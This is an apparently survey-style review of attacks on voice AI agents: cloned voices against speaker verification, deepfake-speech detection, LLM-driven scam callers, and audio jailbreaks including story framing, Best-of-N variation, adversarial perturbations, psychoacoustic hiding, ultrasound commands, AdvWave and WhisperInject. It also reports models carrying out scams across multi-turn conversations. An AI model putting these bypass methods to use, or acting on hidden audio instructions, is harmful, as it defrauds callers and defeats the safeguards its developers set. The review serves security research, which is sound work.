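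The experiment was narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but Hong and colleagues describe a network they trained themselves. They gave each cloning tool 20 minutes of speech, so the acceptance rates don't show what an attacker could do with 30 seconds. The clones did not pass through a telephone line. A line might have lowered their scores, though it would also have affected genuine callers.

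### Asking the language model who is speaking

The language model in an end-to-end agent receives the sound, so a developer could ask it to compare voices instead of installing separate software. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on pairs of recordings. In half the pairs, both recordings came from the same speaker. They made the pairs difficult, for example by pairing different speakers of the same gender or using recordings of one person made more than ten years apart. With the best method of presenting the recordings, accuracy ranged from 50% to 74% (guessing would give 50%). ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated speaker-recognition model, scored between 79% and 99% on the same pairs.

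Ren and colleagues greatly improved one of the models, Kimi-Audio, by training it on speaker comparison. It then scored 78% to 97% and slightly outperformed ECAPA-TDNN on clips under two seconds. They did not test cloned voices, so it's unknown whether the trained model would resist them any better than ECAPA-TDNN did.

General audio models seem to recognise broad traits better than individuals. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) gave five models recordings and had them choose between a correct description of each speaker and a wrong one. Four scored 87% or more when the descriptions differed in gender. When the wrong description was close to the correct one, all five scored between 48% and 52%, which is no better than guessing.

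*AudioTrust* (2025), a broad test of audio-language models, used cloned voices. Each model received a genuine recording of a short phrase such as "Hey Siri", about two seconds long, followed by a clone of it. In one scenario, the model was an assistant that should respond only to its owner. In the other, it guarded the door of a secret laboratory, and its instructions warned that wrongly admitting or refusing someone would be catastrophic. The table lists some of the models and the percentage of clones each rejected.

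| Model | Assistant | Laboratory door |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 92 | 80 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0 | 0 |
| Step-Audio2 | 9 | 93 |
| OpenS2S | 0 | 100 |

AudioTrust reports that stricter instructions consistently improved results. Its table supports this for most models, though GPT-4o mini Audio did worse and Qwen2.5-Omni did not change. The larger problem is that the score counts only rejected clones, so a model that rejected everyone, including the owner, would get 100%. OpenS2S went from accepting every clone to accepting none when the instructions changed, which looks more like a switch from accepting everyone to rejecting everyone than like getting better at telling voices apart. Qwen2-Audio's high scores are doubtful for a similar reason,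 since it performed close to chance on many of the comparisons by Ren and colleagues.

The same models were much better at checking what a caller said than at detecting a cloned voice. AudioTrust also tested them with callers who used emotional pressure and gave an incomplete passphrase. The five closed models rejected 97% of these attempts on average, compared with 45% of the cloned voices. An agent built on one of these models might therefore reject a stranger who gives the wrong password but still admit a cloned voice that gives the correct one.

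All of these models predate GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 4 Live, which may do better. But a model that only answers yes or no would still not give the bank a score on which to set a threshold. *SpeakerLLM* (2026) proposes connecting its audio-language model, which is specialised in comparing speakers, to a conventional scoring system for uses that need a threshold.

### Detecting synthetic speech on the telephone

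A bank can also check whether the voice is synthetic. Detectors look for traces that speech software leaves in the sound. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three tools used in its training. On speech from eight other systems, the rate rose to 24.84%. The second test contained only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is discouraging because an attacker can choose a tool that the detector was not trained on.

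Telephone lines make detection harder by removing high frequencies and compressing what remains. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained simple detectors on clean recordings and tested them under seven conditions, including mobile and landline calls. The equal error rate of a detector using 36 acoustic measurements rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. A detector using only four measurements, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. This second detector was steadier across the seven conditions but barely more accurate in the end. The final test also included synthesisers absent from the training data, so compression does not account for the whole increase. Newer codecs that use neural networks may be worse still. According to *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), they often cause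 severe drops in detection even when the speech sounds good to a listener.

The most realistic test comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti et al., 2025), in which 80 people role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using ten speech synthesisers and at least 16 types of phone. Some fraudulent callers fed the synthetic voice directly into the call, and others played it through a loudspeaker. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of genuine callers, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the direct feeds and 76.3% of the loudspeaker calls. These figures are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech, which is early enough for an agent to act during the call.

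Delgado and colleagues got these results partly by adding synthetic speech sent through real phone calls to the training data. On the realistic calls, a small detector trained on the full dataset did better than models about 90 times its size trained only on the standard public collections. The detectors described above might therefore improve with better data. But the callers in this test were not trying to defeat a detector they knew about, as an adaptive attacker would.

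Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, most alarms would be false if clones were rare. If 10 of a bank's 10,000 calls used a cloned voice fed directly into the line, this detector would flag about 9 of them and 100 genuine customers. Some of those customers might be using synthetic speech, perhaps because they have lost their own voice. An alarm is therefore a better reason to ask for more proof than to end the call.

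A recording of the customer's real voice contains no synthetic speech for the detector to find. *EchoFake* (2025) tested detectors on recordings that included replayed speech, both real and synthetic. One detector had an equal error rate of 6.8% on the public collection it was designed for and 46.3% on the EchoFake recordings, nearly as bad as guessing. Replayed speech was the main source of errors. Replay is most useful against a system that asks every caller for the same phrase, because an attacker can record the phrase once and reuse it.

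### One attacker, many calls

Traditional automated calls play a fixed message. An automated caller built on a language model processes each answer, generates a reply and plays it through a speech synthesiser. The attacker supplies a goal and a persona, then runs as many copies as the phone lines and budget allow. If a trick works on one call in a hundred, a human fraudster may give up before it succeeds, but 1,000 automated calls would produce about ten successes on average.

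*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) tested whether the safety training of commercial models prevents this. Badhe built a scam caller that could plan, remember the conversation and change tactics, and ran it with GPT-4, Claude 3.7 and LLaMA3-70B. The models refused 84–100% of the time when asked for a scam in a single request, but only 17–32% of the time when the software spread the work over a conversation. The caller achieved all its goals in 43–74% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of scam. Claude 3.7 was the most resistant in every scenario, with an average completion rate of 49%, compared with 60% for GPT-4 and 69% for LLaMA3-70B.

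The completion rates mostly measure whether the model kept cooperating. The "victims" were simple scripted programs, and the experiments used text, although the system could also produce speech. Thirteen of the 15 reported percentages are not multiples of 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 runs that Badhe describes for each combination of model and scam. In a separate comparison, five people rated 50 generated transcripts and 50 from real scam calls on a five-point scale. The generated ones scored 3.6 for persuasiveness and the real ones 3.9.

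*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, an automated calling system by Figueiredo and colleagues that connects a language model to a speech synthesiser and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

### A criminal service, and its victims

Criminals can now buy a ready-made AI voice agent for phishing. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform sold in cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It sends emails that imitate security alerts from companies such as Google and Coinbase and contain a phone number. When the recipient calls the number, either a human or an AI agent answers. The AI agent follows a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the account and finally asks for a six-digit verification code. Meanwhile, fake login pages capture the victim's password,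 and the operator can change the page to match the conversation.

Abnormal AI sells protection against this kind of email, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. However, its account includes details from inside the platform, such as a dashboard with 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. It does not report the number of victims or any losses, and an "interaction" is not necessarily a successful theft. ATHR's agent speaks with a synthetic voice, but Abnormal AI does not describe it as cloning anyone's voice.

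The documented victims of cloned and automated voices are mostly people. ATHR targets account holders, and Hong and colleagues cite cloned-voice scams that took more than $200,000 from elderly people. Neither is a confirmed case of a deceived AI agent. The evidence above on agents comes from simulations such as Aegis, whose attacker was a language model with a synthetic voice.

An attacker can also get past an agent by deceiving the customer first. If a bank's agent accepts a one-time code as proof of identity, a caller like ATHR's could obtain the code from the customer and use it before it expires. Because the code is valid, better voice recognition and greater resistance to persuasion would not necessarily stop the attack.

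## Jailbreaks by wording, accent and tone

In a jailbreak, the request itself is harmful, such as asking for step-by-step help with a fraud, whereas a caller with a stolen one-time code can ask for something ordinary. Attackers try to avoid a refusal by presenting the harmful request differently. They mainly change the words in typed text, but in speech they can also change the delivery, such as the accent or emotion, and process the recording.

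### Why refusals learned from text can fail on speech

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests mostly through written examples. They often build an audio-language model by taking a text model already trained this way and adding an encoder and projector, which convert speech into input the model can process. That input then has to trigger refusals the model learned from text.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated which parts of such a model the refusal depends on. They turned 588 harmful requests into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. At a chosen layer of the model, they averaged the internal vectors for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. The result is a direction that separates the two groups. They then removed that direction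 from the model's activity and measured the change in

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ as the first token of its answer. $R$ contains typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ contains openings of a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A higher $G$ means a stronger lean towards refusing.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average $G$ for harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing it at the projector changed the average by only 0.013. A direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect on spoken ones, so refusal of spoken requests seems to rely heavily on what the text model had already learned. In the other four models, refusal also depended much more on the language model's layers than on the audio connection.

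The size of the effect is less certain than where it occurs in the model. When Foo and Lee used more natural harmless requests for the comparison, the drop at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. They used clear readings in one synthetic voice, so the experiment does not cover accents or emotional speech.

A jailbreak can succeed even when the model detects the danger. *AEGIS: Audio Endogenous Guarding via Internal Signals* (2026), unrelated to the call-centre study of the same name, examined six models under audio jailbreaks and found that their internal activity still carried information about the risk, but their tendency to refuse was weak. *SpeechJBB* (2026) found that models refused less often when speakers mixed languages, especially when neither language was English, and that inserting made-up words reduced refusals further. Misunderstanding alone does not explain this result, because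 several models with high jailbreak rates had done well on multilingual reasoning tests.

Models differ greatly in how well their refusals carry over to speech. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) put forbidden questions into fictional stories and raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o's voice mode from 3.3% to 77.8%. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, used a test based on that study. A newer version of GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni. *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have patched this particular weakness, in which case the high score gives little assurance against a new kind of story. Cascaded systems that gave GPT-4o only a transcript refused 97.8% to 98.9% of the time, about as often as the audio version. The choice of language model therefore mattered far more in this test than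 whether the model received audio or a transcript.

### Changing the words, the delivery or the signal

Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on the same ten open models, which have 3 to 30 billion parameters. They converted 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, into speech and gave the models only the audio. The table shows the average success rate with no added defence, and the average time to prepare a request, obtain the answer and judge it.

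| Change | What the recording contains | Tries | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The request in a neutral voice | 1 | 7.1% | 3 s |
| Literal attack | The request with commands to override the rules and not refuse | 1 | 17.6% | 11 s |
| Story framing | The request as part of a role the model must play | 1 | 37.6% | 12 s |
| Dilution | The request among unrelated harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 11 s |
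| Signal variation | The original speech with changes such as pitch, speed, noise or reverberation | up to 20 | 22.3% | 58 s |
| Varied delivery | The request in a different language, accent, emotion, age, gender or pace | up to 20 | 45.8% | 75 s |

Story framing was the most effective change of wording, succeeding more than twice as often as a direct command to ignore the rules. A likely reason is that the model has learned role-play as an ordinary task, whereas an order to drop its rules resembles the jailbreaks that developers train against.

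Varied delivery had the highest success rate, but this is weak evidence about accent and tone. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. The others were machine translations into nine languages, and the results for mixed speech in *SpeechJBB* suggest that language alone can affect refusal. Feng and colleagues chart how often each feature appeared in successful attacks, but warn that these charts do not measure what any one feature contributed. Their review cites one study in which synthetic non-native accents worked better than native ones, and another in which moderately expressed emotion raised the success rate.

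The signal changes left the words intelligible. In a sample of 160 altered recordings, a speech recogniser got 1.9% of the words wrong on average. The changes were everyday audio operations chosen at random, not adversarial audio. Even so, the success rate with up to 20 altered versions of a request was three times the rate with one unaltered try.

Success rates differed widely between models. Story framing succeeded 86% of the time against Voxtral-Small but only 5% against Audio Flamingo 3, which had complied with 22% of the unaltered requests. Signal variation worked on Audio Flamingo 3 in 62% of cases and on Qwen3-Omni in 1%. Varied delivery succeeded more often than story framing on seven of the ten models; the exceptions were Qwen3-Omni and the two Voxtral models. MOSS-Audio-4B appeared the most resistant, with no attack succeeding more than 12% of the time, but it also refused 56% of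 harmless requests. An attacker who knows which model an agent uses can choose the attack that works best on it, so the average is a poor measure of the risk to any one product.

### Best-of-N attacks

The signal and delivery attacks are both forms of Best-of-N, in which one success among $N$ versions of a request is enough. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

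$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ = 5% and $N$ = 12, this comes to about 46%, so a method that works 5% of the time can match the highest success rate in the table after 12 tries.

In practice, repeated tries are not independent. If each of the 20 versions in the delivery attack had an independent 7.1% chance of success, the rate for the unaltered request, the attack would succeed 77% of the time. The observed rate was 45.8%. One possible reason is that some requests fail however the attacker presents them. If half of the requests never succeeded and the rest succeeded on 14.2% of tries, the average would still be 7.1% per try, but 20 tries would succeed for only about 48% of requests.

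In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) recorded people speaking 159 harmful requests and made up to 7,200 versions of each by varying features such as speed, pitch, volume and background noise. At least one version succeeded for 59% of the requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% against both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o Realtime, and 87% against DiVA, an open model.

Success grew steadily with the number of tries, roughly according to the power law

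$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests after 100 tries. With $b$ = 0.3, the power law gives 45% after 1,000 tries, whereas independent tries with equal chances would give 89%. The slower growth is bad news for attackers in a hurry, but it is also predictable. From the first 1,000 audio tries, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate after 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

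They did not find a sound that reliably jailbreaks a model. When they replayed recordings that had worked, the model gave a harmful answer only about 15% of the time. Part of the success came from randomness in the model's answers, so repeating an unaltered request sometimes worked. After 500 tries, though, the altered recordings had succeeded three times as often as plain repetition against GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often against Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the models always chose their highest-scoring token, so replaying the same recording should have produced the same answer. The extra successes there must have come almost entirely from the changes to the recording.

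The comparison with story framing favours varied delivery, which had up to 20 tries. An attack that succeeded on just 3% of independent tries would also reach about 46% after 20. Story framing reached 37.6% with a single story per request, and Feng and colleagues did not test it with 20 different stories.

Story framing looks even more practical when time is taken into account. Varied delivery took about six times as long to gain eight more percentage points. Preparing the recordings takes 43 of the 75 seconds, and an attacker could do that beforehand. But on a live call the recordings have to play at normal speed, so twenty of average length would last about two minutes and twenty seconds, not counting the agent's replies, compared with about 25 seconds for a framed request. An attacker could plausibly make thousands of tries against a developer's interface, but that many would be hard to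 miss on a bank's phone line unless the attacker spread them over many calls.

### How much the tone of voice adds

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persuasive voice makes a story-based jailbreak more effective. The researchers used DeepInception, an existing text jailbreak that hides a request inside nested stories, and had a speech synthesiser read it in a neutral voice and in five styles, including authoritative, warm and playful. The table shows success rates for 520 harmful requests.

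| Model | Typed text | Neutral voice | Best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8% | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.1% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4% | 48.6% | 57.9% |

The paper labels the last column as the authoritative style, but its detailed results show that the column gives the scores of whichever style did best. The authoritative voice scored 53.7% on GPT-4o Realtime, five or six points higher than the neutral voice. Picking the best of five styles afterwards is a mild form of Best-of-N, and it inflates the apparent effect of tone. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate for the neutral voice also differs between the two sets of results, at 80.3% in one and 56.2% in the other.

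Tone had almost no effect without the story. Yu and colleagues also read out 300 plain harmful requests in neutral and urgent voices. The urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about two and four more successful requests. These figures suggest that delivery mainly helps an attack that already works through its wording, although Yu and colleagues argue that delivery alone can work as an attack.

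The paper's headline figure, a 98.26% success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a more elaborate procedure that used AdvWave, an existing audio attack, to revise the requests over 30 rounds in response to the model's answers. AdvWave reached 89.61% with a neutral voice. Varying the voice style and carrying the best-scoring voice forward from each round added nearly nine points, so most of the success came from the repeated revision.

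The attack on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded less often in speech than in text, but not because the model refused more. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were real refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly or did both. A more capable version without these faults could well be less safe.

All of these recordings used synthetic speech. In a small test with human speakers, the authoritative voice succeeded on 55% of 20 requests against GPT-4o, compared with 45% for plain speech and 50% for text. The difference between the two voices is only two requests, too few to tell whether real voices have the same effect.

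### False claims inside a recording

Speech can also mislead a model about what is in a recording. For example, someone might play a recording of waves and ask how far away the seagulls are, when it contains none. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models often accept such a question and describe the missing sound. When asked directly whether it heard seagulls, Gemini 3 Pro correctly said no, but it described them when the question assumed they were there.

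Seth and colleagues then put the false claim into the audio by starting the recording with a synthetic voice that mentioned hearing the missing sound. They asked the models about the edited recording. The table shows how often models accepted the claim when the sound was plausible for the scene and the question assumed it was present.

| Model | False claim only in the typed question | False claim also spoken in the recording |
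|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| R1-AQA | 77.6% | 93.2% |

The version with the spoken claim misled models more often in 20 of 24 comparisons, across six models and four types of test. However, the experiment does not show that speech is more convincing than text, because the two versions also differed in other ways. In the comparison above, the audio version made the false claim twice, in the recording and in the question, while the text version made it once. In the tests with neutral questions, the text version asked whether a particular sound was present, while the audio version asked for a description of everything in the recording. R1-AQA accepted plausible false sounds 80.1% of the time in the first case and 10.5% in the second.

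Asking Qwen2.5-Omni to reason step by step raised its error rate from 68.7% to 82.9% on questions that assumed an implausible sound. Training on 120,000 pairs of good and bad answers worked better, lowering the error rate for plausible sounds from 79.2% to 40.2% when the claim was only in the question. When the claim was also spoken, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 86.6%.

These false claims contain no harmful request, so they are not jailbreaks in the strict sense. But an agent that acts on recordings could make the same error. For example, if a caller mentions an earlier approval in a voicemail, the agent might treat the approval as a fact. Seth et al. tested only sounds, so it remains unclear how often models would accept such a claim.

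### When a jailbreak ends in an action

A jailbroken voice agent may carry out a harmful request itself, whereas a jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) gave models tools and 736 spoken requests to misuse them, covering harms such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. About a third of the requests were in English and the rest in six Indian languages. The models had explicit instructions to refuse harmful requests.

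The table shows how often each system refused. The last column shows how often the system filled in the details of a tool call correctly on ordinary English tasks. The cascaded systems all used the speech recogniser Whisper.

| System | Refused, English | Refused, Indian languages | Correct details, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (end-to-end) | 19.7% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (end-to-end) | 7.5% | 15.3% | 19.7% |
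| Kimi-Audio (end-to-end) | 51.8% | 2.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B (cascaded) | 56.0% | 46.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B (cascaded) | 59.6% | 38.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (cascaded) | 39.0% | 47.1% | 60.6% |

The cascaded systems refused more often overall, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of processing audio directly. The cascaded systems also used different language models, most of them larger and some trained specifically to use tools. When both designs used the same underlying model, as with GPT-4o in *AHELM*, they refused about equally often.

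A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to carry it out. Qwen2.5-Omni failed to refuse about 80% of the harmful English requests, but it got the details right in fewer than 2% of ordinary tasks, so it would probably have failed at most of the harmful ones too. Kimi-Audio is more worrying because, in the Indian languages, it refused only 2.7% of harmful requests and filled in the details correctly in 28.2% of ordinary tasks.

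Much of the caution these systems showed depended on the instruction to refuse. When Jain and colleagues removed that instruction in a smaller test, the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama systems fell to about a quarter of their previous level. The researchers did not test closed models or live calls, and they judged whether a system refused, not whether a harmful action would have gone through.

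## How a sound can carry an instruction that listeners miss

Anyone who overhears a spoken jailbreak can tell what the caller wants, because the harmful request is in the words. With adversarial audio, an attacker can hide the request by altering a harmless recording. People still hear, for example, a question about the weather, but the model responds as if it had heard something else. The alteration usually contains no words, not even a second voice whispering in the background.

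### Computing the change

An audio-language model assigns each possible next token a probability that depends on the waveform it has received. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the response has a probability of 1%. Attackers usually work with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. The loss is 4.6 in this example, and it falls as the response becomes more likely.

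The attacker chooses a response $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ to the waveform $x$ that makes the loss as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ is the most the attacker may change any one sample, which is a single number in the waveform. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this formula as the typical one. In that paper $f$ is a speech recogniser and $y$ is a false transcript, but $y$ can be any text the model can produce.

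To solve the problem, attackers apply the method that developers use to train models, but they adjust the recording instead of the model's parameters. They compute a gradient, which shows for each audio sample whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. They then move each sample a little in the direction that lowers the loss, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat with a new gradient. These are white-box attacks because they need this gradient.

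Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A second of speech often contains 16,000 samples. Suppose that changing any one of them by the permitted amount shifts the loss by 0.001. If every change lowers the loss, it falls by 16 in total, which makes the response almost nine million times as likely. With random noise of the same size, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about $0.001\times\sqrt{16{,}000}$, or 0.13. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against a much quieter sound that an attacker has computed.

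The sum of the samples' effects is accurate only close to the original recording, because each sample's effect changes as the others change. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found that following the first gradient in a straight line lowered the loss quickly at first, but stopped lowering it before the speech recogniser produced the chosen phrase. They got the phrase by taking many steps and recalculating the gradient at each one.

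### Measuring how loud the change is

Engineers compare a recording with an added sound by means of the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{change}}}$$

At 30 dB, the recording has 1,000 times the power of the change. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the change has about one thirty-second of the recording's amplitude. At 20 dB, the change has a hundredth of the recording's power and a tenth of its amplitude.

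Carlini and Wagner used a related measure that compares the loudest sample of the change with the loudest sample of the recording. They tried to make DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, transcribe each of 100 speech recordings as ten different false phrases. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with an average change of −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. However, 95% of the changes were spread between −45 and −15 dB. At −15 dB, the loudest sample of the change is 18% as large as the loudest sample of the speech. Qin and colleagues note that people can still hear these changes.

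The attack also made the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech, although this took a louder change of −20 dB on average. Making the recogniser miss speech altogether was easier and took a change of less than −45 dB.

The quietest changes were also fragile, and random noise too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech was enough to undo them. Carlini and Wagner could make changes that survived such noise, but these had to be about 10 dB louder. To survive MP3 compression, the changes had to be about 15 dB louder, with about 32 times the power. None of their recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker.

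### Hiding the change from the ear

A limit on amplitude doesn't account for how people hear. A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in pitch, so a loud tone at 1,000 hertz can make a faint tone at 1,100 hertz inaudible while leaving an equally faint one at 5,000 hertz easy to hear. MP3 compression uses a model of human hearing to save space by discarding detail that listeners wouldn't notice. An attacker can use the same model to find where in a recording a sound can be added without being heard.

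Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this to Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser. They hid a chosen text in up to 98% of cases, and needed less than two minutes on a desktop processor for ten seconds of audio. With the hearing model, the average signal-to-noise ratio was between 17.9 and 21.8 dB, depending on how strictly they applied it. Even at 21.8 dB, the change has about 1/150 of the recording's power, considerably more than in the 30 dB example. Total power is a poor guide to what people notice because it does not depend on where in the sound the change lies.

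They also ran two listening tests. In the first, 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room typed out what they heard. They got 12.6% of the words wrong in both the original and the altered recordings, and nobody picked up the hidden text. Even when they heard the change on its own, they did not recognise it as speech. In the second test, listeners compared altered recordings with the originals and usually rated the originals higher. So listeners could hear a difference, but not the hidden text. This is often good enough for an attacker, because a victim rarely has the original for comparison and may take the difference for a poor recording.

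Qin and colleagues reduced the audible difference further. They first found a small change that fooled the recogniser, then removed the limit on its amplitude and penalised only the part that rose above the masking threshold, so the change could be fairly strong wherever a louder sound covered it. They report that every attack still made the recogniser output the full sentence they had chosen, and that a study with human listeners confirmed the changes were effectively imperceptible.

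Masking has a weakness because it puts the change in the part of the sound that a defender can most easily discard. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their recordings as MP3s, the hidden text came out garbled, but the recogniser did not recover the original words either. They expected that training a recogniser on compressed audio would force attackers to make audible changes but would not remove the vulnerability.

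Attackers can also disguise an audible change as an ordinary sound, such as a car horn or an echo. A listener who hears a car horn in a voicemail has no particular reason to suspect an attack.

People cannot hear ultrasound, which is sound above roughly 20,000 hertz, but many microphones respond to it. These microphones also distort strong signals slightly, which creates lower frequencies. If tones of 30,000 and 30,400 hertz arrive together, the microphone's output can contain their difference, 400 hertz, which is within the range of speech. An attacker can encode a spoken command in ultrasound so that the distortion recreates the command in the microphone's output, while people nearby hear nothing.

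Schönherr and colleagues describe DolphinAttack, an ultrasonic method by Zhang and colleagues. The recogniser receives an ordinary spoken command and transcribes it correctly, so this isn't adversarial audio in the strict sense, and the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. The attacker does need test recordings made with the particular microphone, to fit the signal to it, and a suitable loudspeaker near the device, because an ordinary phone line cannot carry ultrasound.

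### From false transcripts to actions

Early attacks on speech recognisers produced a false transcript, and any damage depended on the software that used it. A smart speaker might carry out a command, whereas a dictation program would only show a strange sentence. When the target is a language model, the attacker can choose the response. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) showed that altered sounds could make a model write an instruction into its answer. The answer then became part of the conversation, so the instruction influenced what the model said next. Chen and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept that was limited to case studies on two models and used changes that people could hear.

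The same attack can do more harm when the agent has tools. A tool call is also a series of tokens, so the attacker can use one as the response $y$ in the formula above. If the model produces the call, ordinary software runs it, and nobody has to read or believe anything. In some ways a tool call is harder to get right than a harmful answer, because a small mistake in a function's name or an email address can make it fail.

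Chen and colleagues point out that an agent is also harder to attack than a speech recogniser. A speech recogniser receives little besides the recording, whereas an agent also responds to instructions and requests that a third party cannot see. They designed AudioHijack for this case, but in most of the attacks below, the attacker controls everything the model receives.

### AdvWave and the problem of rounding

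Rounding sound to discrete tokens interrupts the gradient calculation. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) splits the calculation into two steps. It first ignores the waveform and searches for a series of audio tokens that would produce the response the attacker wants. It then alters the sound until the encoder's vectors fall closest to the codebook entries for those tokens. The gradient in the second step doesn't have to pass through the rounding, because the attacker already knows the target tokens.

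Kang and colleagues also matched the target response to the way the model normally answers. Many attacks aim for an opening such as "Sure!", but models differ in how they begin an answer. The researchers replaced each harmful request with a harmless one of the same form, such as asking how to make a cake, and used the model's reply as a pattern for the harmful answer.

The table shows how often a judging model rated three open models' answers to 520 spoken requests as harmful. The middle column gives the best result from three text jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesiser.

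| Model | Plain spoken request | Best text jailbreak, read aloud | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 5.3% | 17.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Llama-Omni | 52.3% | 54.6% | 75.1% |

AdvWave did best on all three, but the size of its gain varied. Llama-Omni already answered more than half of the plain requests, so there was less safety training to defeat.

The speaker first makes the harmful request in plain words. Only the computed sound that follows is disguised, as a short noise that another model has helped to make resemble a car horn or a barking dog. This works for a caller when nobody else is listening, but it would not fool a user who listened to the recording. Kang and colleagues say that people cannot distinguish the noise from natural sound. On their stealth scale, where an unaltered recording scores 1, the attack averaged 0.71. That score combines human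 ratings with two computed measures, so we can't tell from it how convincing listeners found the noise.

Kang and colleagues report a nearly perfect success rate against GPT-4o, but this has little to do with altered sound. They had no access to GPT-4o's parameters, so they had a language model reword each request up to 30 times, using role-play and persuasion, and converted the results to speech in a normal synthetic voice. Recordings they had optimised on SpeechGPT did poorly against GPT-4o.

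### WhisperInject: a harmful answer to a question about the weather

The WhisperInject attack uses a recording that contains no harmful request. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) started with a synthetic voice asking "How's the weather today?" and altered the recording until the model gave a harmful answer unrelated to the weather.

The first stage finds a target answer. The researchers alter the model's input and have the model generate several answers to a harmful request. A judging model scores each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 10 (detailed help). The researchers then adjust the input to make the high-scoring answers more likely, and repeat this until an answer scores at least 9 or they reach the maximum number of rounds. Because the model wrote the answer, it is in the model's own style, and Dingeto and colleagues argue that this makes it an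 easier target than text written by the attacker.

In the second stage, they apply the general formula with the weather question as $x$ and the answer from the first stage as $y$. They change the waveform until the model gives that answer or one close to it. The two stages together took 10 to 15 minutes per request on a powerful graphics processor.

They tested five open models on 23 requests from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, both public collections. The table gives success rates according to two of their three evaluators. StrongREJECT counts an answer as a success only if it is reasonably specific and convincing, while LlamaGuard counts any answer it classifies as unsafe.

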